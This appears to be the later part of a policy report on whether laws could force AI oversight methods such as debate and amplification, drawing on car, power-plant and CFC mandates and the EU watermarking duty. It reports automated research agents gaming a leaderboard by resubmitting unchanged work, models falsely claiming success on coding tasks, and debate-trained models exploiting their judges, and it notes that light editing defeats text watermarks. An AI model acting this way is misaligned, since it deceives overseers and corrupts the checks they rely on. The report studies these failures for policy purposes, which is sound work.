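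Bowkis and colleagues also accept that splitting a question helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole. If the parts aren't easier to judge, other methods may be available. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) proposes asking specialists which answers they can rule out. A heart specialist who cannot diagnose a patient may still know that the heart is not the problem.

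The reply works well for problems where a poor split only wastes time. It works less well where a split loses the point of the question, as in the deception tests, because the combined answer is worse than a direct one and the model still learns from it. Critics accept that factories and markets successfully divide up a great deal of work, but they doubt that every important part of a problem as hard as making advanced AI safe can be divided, and one part that can't be could spoil the result.

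### Related techniques at AI laboratories

Three techniques that share something with amplification have moved beyond toy problems.

**Model-written critiques.** In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), OpenAI researchers trained models to point out errors in AI-written code. Evaluators preferred these critiques to human ones in 63% of cases where the code contained naturally occurring errors. The critics also found hundreds of mistakes in ChatGPT training data that people had rated "flawless". They sometimes reported bugs that did not exist, though people working with a critic did so less often than the critic alone. This is good evidence that critiques work on a company's real data, but it does not show that OpenAI relies on them routinely.

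**AI feedback.** Anthropic introduced constitutional AI in 2022 and has said that it uses the method to train its Claude models. A model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles, and AI judgements replace many of the human ratings in training. *Minimal Oversight* (2026) objects that a model reviewing its own work has an incentive to favour producing answers over checking them.

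**Multi-agent task splitting.** In 2025 Anthropic described how Claude's research feature works. A lead agent divides the user's request among other agents, which search separately, and the lead agent then combines their findings. This looks most like amplification, but it is meant to make work faster and more thorough, and no person sees or combines the parts.

### Is this partial deployment?

If amplification is defined broadly, these companies already use part of it, because AI systems help people judge or produce work that would be too much for one person. Wu and colleagues used a fairly broad definition when they counted their book summaries as amplification. A narrower definition requires the whole cycle, in which a person directs how the task is split and a new model learns from the result. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) seems closer to the narrower definition, since it lists iterated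 amplification and recursive reward modelling among techniques that nobody had yet evaluated on realistic tasks, even though it appeared four years after the book summaries.

The narrow definition is more useful for judging maturity, because the hope that a person could supervise a much more capable system rests on the whole cycle, which a single critique or a team of search agents does not test. A broad definition could also let existing products satisfy a requirement for something new, as landfill gas did for cellulosic fuel. Companies may be closer to the full cycle than they have said, for example if they train new models on answers that teams of agents produced.

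| Method | What it lacks compared with the full cycle | Step on the maturity scale |
|---|---|---|
| Iterated amplification | Nothing, but a program replaced the person | 2 (laboratory demonstration), on toy problems only |
| Book summaries | A person or model to do the splitting; a final model that works directly | 2 |
| Recursive reward modelling | The person grades answers instead of combining parts | 1 (idea), or 2 if the book summaries count |
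| Recursive critique | Splitting; training on the results | 2 |
| Model-written critiques | Splitting; the repeated cycle | 3 (prototype tested in real conditions) |
| AI feedback | Splitting; a person who combines the parts | 4 (product in use), as a training method |
| Multi-agent task splitting | A person who combines the parts; training on the results | 4, as a way of doing work |

The ratings for AI feedback and multi-agent splitting describe how widely companies use them, not how well they let people supervise AI. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) argues that when AI systems hand tasks to each other, the work is currently too opaque for robust oversight.

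## What the cases imply for requiring debate or amplification by law

The table compares the industrial cases. Maturity is rated on the four-step scale used throughout: idea (1), laboratory demonstration (2), prototype tested in real conditions (3) and product in use (4). The years are approximate and run from the rule to general use.

| Case and year of the rule | Maturity at the time | What was new afterwards | Years to general use | Other ways to comply | What happened to the deadline |
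|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxidation catalyst, 1970 | 3 | Longer life, tougher honeycomb, unleaded petrol | 5 | Engine changes | Suspended, but interim limits still favoured converters |
| Three-way catalyst, 1970 | Between 1 and 2 | Closed-loop control of the fuel mixture | 11 | Few at the strictest limit | Postponed, then Congress relaxed the limit |
| Airbags, 1970 | Between 2 and 3 | Better sensors and inflators, later gentler airbags | More than 20 | Automatic belts | Postponed repeatedly, cancelled, then reinstated |
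| Sulphur scrubbers, 1971 | 3 in the US, 4 in London | Control of scale, dry scrubbing | 10 for reliable use | Low-sulphur coal, until 1979 | Rule stayed, but covered only new plants |
| CFC aerosols, 1978 | 4 | Very little | Switch already under way | Other propellants, pumps, roll-ons | No known delay |
| CFC refrigerants, 1987 | 2 | Manufacturing process, compressor oils | 9 | Several chemicals | Governments brought it forward |
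| CFC solvents, 1987 | 4 for washing with water, unclear for no-clean soldering | Some of the no-clean process | 9 or fewer | Water, terpenes, no cleaning | Governments brought it forward |
| Zero-emission cars, 1990 | 3 for the car, lower for a competitive battery | Hybrids and car electronics; the battery came from elsewhere | 31 for a 10% share | Hybrids and very clean petrol cars | Weakened until 2003, tightened in 2012 |
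| Cellulosic fuel, 2007 | 3 | Large plants, which closed | Not reached | Landfill gas, purchased credits | EPA cut the target to match expected output |

### Where invention appeared

The control system behind the three-way catalyst is the best candidate for an induced invention. Dry scrubbing and no-clean soldering are weaker candidates because it is less clear what existed before the rules. In all three, engineers seem to have combined known parts, such as fuel injectors or spray dryers. No row shows a rule leading to a method whose basic science was unknown when the government acted.

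These inventions appeared where a rule stopped the industry from using its usual methods. The strictest nitrogen oxide limit ruled out lean-burn engines, the 1979 sulphur standard ruled out relying on cleaned coal alone, and the Montreal Protocol was ending the supply of the old solvent. Where the rules allowed a cheaper option, firms usually took it, as they did with automatic belts, low-sulphur coal, landfill gas and very clean petrol cars.

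A method's maturity is a poor guide to how long it will take to reach wide use. The oxidation catalyst and cellulosic ethanol both started at the third step, but the catalyst was in most new cars within five years, while cellulosic ethanol still has no real industry after nineteen. HFC-134a started a step lower and took about nine years. It helped that chemists could predict from its properties that it would work, whereas nobody could similarly predict how well a factory would process thousands of tons of gritty straw.

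The sample is small and not random. Legislators rarely require a technology that nobody has even prototyped, so a list of famous mandates will include many technologies that already existed, whether or not mandates can prompt invention.

### Where debate and amplification belong

| Method | Maturity | Main development still needed | Existing method that a loose rule might accept |
|---|---|---|---|
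| Debate | 2 | Training a capable model with it on real work, and measuring the judges' errors | A single AI-written critique |
| Amplification | 2, on toy problems only | Running the full cycle with people, on questions that don't split neatly | AI feedback, or agents that divide up a task |

AI feedback and AI critiques are closer to everyday use, but each lacks essential parts of the full methods. Debate and amplification have both succeeded under conditions that the experimenters chose, which is all the second step requires. One could still argue for a lower rating, because nobody has shown that either method works on questions people cannot check.

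Judged by maturity alone, HFC-134a is the closest case. But a refrigerant has the same vapour pressure in a laboratory as in a refrigerator, while the theory behind debate and amplification depends on assumptions about people. Bowkis and colleagues point out that the original proposals assume one person can judge each part of a problem correctly, which may not hold for research on AI safety. It is therefore uncertain whether the methods work at all for their main purpose, as well as what they would cost.

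The three-way catalyst was no more mature in 1970 than debate and amplification are now, and it succeeded. But its developers could put a car on a test bench and find out the same day whether a change had helped.

### Do mandates only deploy?

A critic of an oversight mandate could argue that technology-forcing laws only spread existing methods, so a law requiring debate or amplification would be premature. That premise is slightly too strong, because closed-loop control counts against it. The selection of cases also makes the premise look better supported than it is.

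A legal requirement can also help develop a method that already exists. Utilities learned to run scrubbers reliably because the law gave them a reason to keep using scrubbers while they were still unreliable. No one has comparable experience with debate. If a law led several companies to train large models with it, they would probably learn things they could not learn from experiments on exam questions.

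The conclusion is more convincing than the premise, but for a different reason. When an early scrubber broke down, the plant released sulphur dioxide that it would have released without one, but an airbag could kill somebody who would otherwise have survived. Debate is more like the airbag, because training could teach a model to exploit its judge, and the developer might then trust the judge's verdict. Bowkis and colleagues worry about this kind of error, a safety assessment that is persuasive but wrong. In most fields later results expose such mistakes, but here a dangerous system might be released before anyone finds the mistake.

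### Does regulation create the incentive to invent?

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside accept in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) that regulation does not itself create technical solutions. They argue that it can create strong incentives to develop and implement them, because companies will be more willing to work on certain safety measures if they cannot sell a product without them. They want regulators to act before a catastrophe rather than write the rules "in blood", as people say happened in aviation.

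Carvão (2024) argues in *The Dual Imperative* that containing catastrophic risks will take technical invention beyond today's leading models, and that regulation is required to create incentives for the research. His examples include liquid neural networks, which keep adapting after training, and generative flow networks, which learn to sample from complicated distributions. These are alternative designs for AI systems rather than ways of supervising them, so his argument supports a broad research incentive better than a debate mandate.

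The history of CFCs supports the idea that regulation can prompt companies to develop new methods. Producers stopped work on substitutes when they no longer expected a rule and resumed it when they expected one again. But a rule only gives companies an incentive to comply, and the investment calculation in the first section shows that this can easily differ from an incentive to invent.

Suppose an AI company has annual revenue of €20 billion and faces a fine of 3%, or €600 million, with a 50% chance of enforcement. Research to make debate work in training would cost €50 million and have a 20% chance of success. If the company has no other way to comply, success saves an expected €300 million. The research is worth 0.2 × €300 million = €60 million, so the company funds it.

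Now suppose the regulator will also accept AI-written critiques, which the company can add for €5 million. If the research succeeds, it saves the company only that €5 million, so the research is worth 0.2 × 5 = €1 million. The company buys the critiques and cancels the research, even though the fine and the chance of enforcement haven't changed.

AI companies have a motive that electric utilities lacked, because better supervision during training could give them a better product. If a working form of debate would bring in €500 million in profit, a company would have reason to spend €100 million on the research even without a law. That motive is weaker for the hidden errors that debate is meant to find, and probably strongest for errors that customers notice.

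Outside suppliers could also change the calculation, as Engelhard did for catalysts. Carvão describes "regulatory markets", in which governments define the result they want and private regulators compete to check that AI companies achieve it. An early version of California's SB 813, from 2025, proposed a related system in which approved private bodies would certify developers' safety practices. A private regulator could profit from inventing a better check, but it could also win customers by being lenient. Carvão acknowledges the risk of capture and the need for government supervision.

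### Should the technology come first?

The opposite view is that technology makes regulation possible, so people who want better rules should build better tools first. Fuel-economy standards, for example, depended on the chassis dynamometer, a set of rollers on which a stationary car can repeat the same drive. Tools that make a requirement cheap to meet also give companies less reason to fight it.

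Arbel (2026) similarly argues in *Catalytic Regulation* that researchers don't yet know enough to write good standards for AI, and that "we do not yet have the three-point seat belt for AI." His model is Volvo, which made that belt standard in 1959 and let competitors use the design. American law didn't require seat belts in new cars until 1968.

The cases support this view for measurement. A court objected to the airbag rule because the test dummy was inadequate, although airbag prototypes existed. For the methods themselves, waiting has worked less well. Hardly anyone patented sulphur controls until national standards seemed likely, despite years of federal research funding, and few buyers chose General Motors' airbags when they were optional. Arbel's own history includes a similar failure, in which Ford offered seat belts for $9 in 1956 and gained no competitive advantage.

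It would therefore make sense to develop the test first and then use a rule to spur development of the method. This order is harder to follow for oversight, because anyone who could reliably tell when a judge had been fooled would already have much of what debate is supposed to provide.

### Does AI-run research change the pace?

All the timetables in the table reflect development by human engineers. If AI systems can do the development, a method at the second step might reach the third in months, and a legislator could reasonably set an earlier deadline.

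*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), an Anthropic study released in August, provides the best evidence so far. Teams of five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in small AI models, one at a time. These included deception, giving in to jailbreaks, and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief). Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip, received a score and tried again. Each team had up to 48 hours.

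For each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

share closed = (new score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score)

The agents then tried to raise the geometric mean across three to five benchmarks. If a method closed 90% of the gap on one benchmark and 10% on another, the ordinary average would be 50%, but the geometric mean would be √(0.9 × 0.1), or 30%. A method that closed none of the gap on even one benchmark scored zero overall, so agents could not succeed by working only on the easy ones.

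The agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the behaviour. Their best methods also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. On the seven behaviours where researchers compared the agents with people, they overtook the best human proposal after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour, against $150 for a human researcher.

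The comparison between the agents and people was not quite fair. The 28 human researchers had up to eight hours to write down an idea and could not revise it after seeing results, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Anthropic reports that on deception the agents closed 85% of the gap and six human researchers closed 20%, but the human figure is an average. The best human proposal came much closer, and the agents' best method performed 20% better than it did. Chen and colleagues treat the result mainly as evidence that agents can find promising methods for people to refine.

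Much like the regulated firms, the agents had a target and a deadline and mostly improved existing methods. On sycophancy, 98% of their proposals used one published approach, training the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. On power seeking, 95% used a standard family of methods that train a model on preferred and rejected answers. When Chen and colleagues made some agents propose more novel methods, results on a separate behavioural audit were much better for power seeking but worse for sycophancy.

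In a more ambitious test, Claude Sonnet 5 produced training data for an early version of the stronger Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the early version scored 65% on the audit, while the fully trained version that Anthropic released scored 72%. The audit covered only the ten behaviours.

The main difficulty for debate and amplification is that the study needed benchmarks. Chen and colleagues contrast the failures they studied with "hard-to-supervise alignment tasks like scalable oversight", and say their results may not carry over to open-ended research. They also expect slower progress on failures that appear only after days of work. An agent running experiments one after another can fit at most 96 half-hour experiments into 48 hours. If each test of debate training took two weeks, it could run only 26 in a year.

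The boundary is not completely firm. In an earlier project, described on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, agents worked on training a strong model with supervision only from a weaker one, and they outperformed human researchers. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) presents that project as a contribution to scalable oversight. Bowkis and colleagues note that human researchers had supplied the measure of success, so the agents were again improving a score chosen for them. If researchers could build a similarly good measure for debate, agents might develop it quickly.

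The agents would also need supervision. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by agents that resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a lucky score. Other models have done worse on impossible coding tasks. In tests cited by Bowkis and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of samples. A company that used such agents to develop an oversight method would have to check their work before that method was available.

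### The EU already requires one immature AI technique

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act is a more direct test of a mandate. It requires companies whose systems generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output so that software can recognise it as artificial. The marking must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible".

Systems launched from 2 August 2026 had to comply immediately. Older ones had until 2 December (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). That grace period has now ended (law firm William Fry, *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline*, 2026). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher, with a lower ceiling for small companies.

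Text is the hardest medium to watermark, because it has no pixels or sound to hide a signal in. A language model often has several suitable choices for the next word. A watermark uses a secret key to favour some of them, and a detector with the key checks whether the favoured words appear more often than they would by chance.

In a simple version, the key favours half of all possible words at each point. Ordinary text of n words would contain about n/2 favoured ones. If a text contains g, the strength of the evidence is

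z = (g − n/2) ÷ (√n ÷ 2)

Suppose a watermark raises the share of favoured words from 50% to 60%. A 400-word text then has 240 favoured words instead of 200, which gives z = 4, a result that would very rarely happen by chance. For a 200-word text, z falls to 2.8. If somebody replaces a quarter of the words in the 400-word text at random, it has about 230 favoured words and z = 3. In many schemes, the favoured words also depend on the words before them, so replacing one word also weakens the evidence from the words after it.

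OpenAI's figures show the same weaknesses. Clubic's *L’UE impose un marquage pour les contenus générés par IA* reports that the company's detector finds its watermark in about 95% of passages of 400 tokens, roughly three paragraphs, and in about 80% of passages half as long. Replacing 10% of the words with synonyms cuts detection from 92% to 66%, and replacing a quarter cuts it to 17%. Outsiders cannot easily check these figures, because OpenAI produced them itself and gives the detector only to researchers and organisations it approves.

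The duty seems to have changed what companies do. OpenAI switched on its text watermark in November, a few weeks before the deadline, and only for users in the EU, a restriction that would be hard to explain without the law. Since August, Anthropic has marked text worldwide if it comes from a model launched after the duty began, but Clubic reported at the December deadline that the company was still preparing to mark text from older models.

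There is less evidence that the law led to invention. Google was already watermarking text from its Gemini chatbot in 2024, and OpenAI acknowledged that year that it had an unreleased text watermark. Companies could already expect an EU requirement by then, so the law may have encouraged some of this work. But the technique was at least a prototype before the requirement took effect, and OpenAI mainly needed a reason to use the watermark it had.

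The wording gives companies little reason to develop better watermarks. If the best technically feasible watermark disappears after light editing, it may still be enough to comply. A company that invented a more durable one might only raise the standard it had to meet, which is the problem Jaffe and colleagues identified with "best available" controls.

A voluntary code fills in the details. It generally recommends at least two machine-readable layers of marking for material other than text, according to Dagens PS's *2 december* (2026), a Swedish news report. Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral AI and Meta have signed it. The European Commission says that its enforcement for signatories will focus on whether they follow the code. Loyens & Loeff's *AI Act Transparency Obligations* (2026) notes that companies using other methods must show that those methods satisfy Article 50. Because following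 the code is the safest way to comply, the performance standard has become closer to a technology standard.

Enforcement is also uneven. Sweden's telecoms regulator is responsible for checking the marks only until 31 December 2026, after which it becomes part of a new agency. According to Dagens PS, the new agency's instructions do not mention supervision under the AI Act.

A duty to supervise AI training "as far as technically feasible" would probably have the same result. Companies would adopt AI critiques or AI feedback, a code would list these as good practice, and few companies would have a legal reason to develop full debate.

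### Choosing a design

Current laws on the most capable models do not require debate or amplification. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, describes California's SB 53 as focused on transparency. SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, while the EU presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ has high-impact capabilities. Carvão lists the EU's additional duties for general-purpose models as documentation, adversarial testing, incident reporting and cybersecurity. The EU's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems effectively while they are in use, but the EU has postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 and August 2028.

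A legislator who wanted to go further could require a specific method. This would be the easiest rule to check, but probably the worst for debate. A company could comply by having two copies of a model exchange one message each in front of a judge that ignored them. A definition strict enough to prevent this might exclude better versions of debate. For example, a law based on the 2018 debate game could forbid the prover-estimator protocol.

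A performance standard would instead set a maximum rate of undetected serious errors and leave the method open. Bowkis and colleagues suggest two kinds of test that could help. One uses questions that a specialist can check but the supervisor cannot, and the other uses finished research projects whose results appeared after the model's training data ended. The developer could also plant errors in a sample of its own projects. To show with 95% confidence that supervisors miss fewer than 1% of them, it would have to plant about 300 and catch every one, because a system that missed 1% would still pass 300 checks about 5% of the time:

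0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

Planted errors may be easier to find than real ones, because training on human approval tends to leave the mistakes that people overlook. A single public test would also be a poor target. Chen and colleagues found that improving a model on only one benchmark did not produce results that generalised. Even extensive tests can miss a serious problem. Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release audits had given no warning of the severe misalignment it later found.

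Staged targets would cope better with this uncertainty. The law could first require developers to publish how often their supervisors miss known errors, then set limits once a technical panel had seen what was achievable. The Montreal Protocol worked roughly like this, but it depended on countries and companies believing that the first limits were binding. "Marginal-risk" clauses already give AI companies a possible excuse, because they would let a developer consider releasing a less safe model if competitors have done so. Uuk (2026) reports in *The Watermarking Era* that the EU's AI Office would accept these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with suitable evidence. If regulators accepted them more readily, each company could cite its least careful rival to justify releasing a less safe model.

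*Automated Compliance* proposes another design, the "automatability trigger". A legislature passes a rule now, but the rule takes effect only when AI tools can do most of the compliance work cheaply. The paper's example is a ban on exporting, without permission, AI models that would help an untrained person engineer a pathogen. The ban would start one month after the US Secretary of Commerce found that an automated test could identify such models. The test would need false positive and false negative rates of no more than 1% each, cost no more than $10,000 per model and be available to every company on fair terms.

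Even at that accuracy, if 10 of 1,000 models were dangerous, the test would correctly flag about 10 and wrongly flag about 10 others, so about half of its warnings would be false. The sample text sensibly requires a summary that a person can review.

This is close to California's two-device rule of the 1960s. A trigger would protect small companies from a requirement they could not afford, but an AI company that disliked the rule would have little reason to build the tool that brought it into force. According to the paper, the promise of a market will attract developers, but California's independent device makers did not get the market they were promised. The paper also recommends an advance market commitment, which could reduce that risk because a government promises to buy a product that meets set conditions. The paper notes that a trigger could come too late if dangerous capabilities arrive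 before the compliance tools.

A legal requirement to use debate might take effect only after an independent finding that the method had caught a set share of errors on real projects, which is the third step on the maturity scale. But the paper also suggests that regulators could presume companies have complied if they use an approved tool. This would be risky for oversight, because the first approved tool would become the cheap method that makes further research unprofitable.

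Public money could pay for the work that has to come before any of these rules. Arbel proposes tax credits for safety research, modelled on the 1983 law that encouraged American drug companies to work on rare diseases. He argues that rich companies need an incentive to shift resources to safety more than they need additional resources. OpenAI, he writes, promised its safety team 20% of the computing power it had secured but provided 1–2%. He acknowledges that safety research is difficult to distinguish from ordinary product development, since models often score better on safety tests simply because they are more capable.

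He also recommends procurement preferences, a presidential medal and a public safety leaderboard, and thinks prestige would be hard to game. But the automated researchers in Anthropic's study had a leaderboard, and their most common form of cheating was resubmitting the same work to try to rank higher.

The scrubber programme suggests a more practical use of the money. A government could pay several teams to train models with debate or amplification on real research projects, as the EPA paid for prototypes at Shawnee, and have independent specialists check the judges' verdicts. Its contracts could require the teams to publish failed runs too, which companies otherwise have little reason to do.
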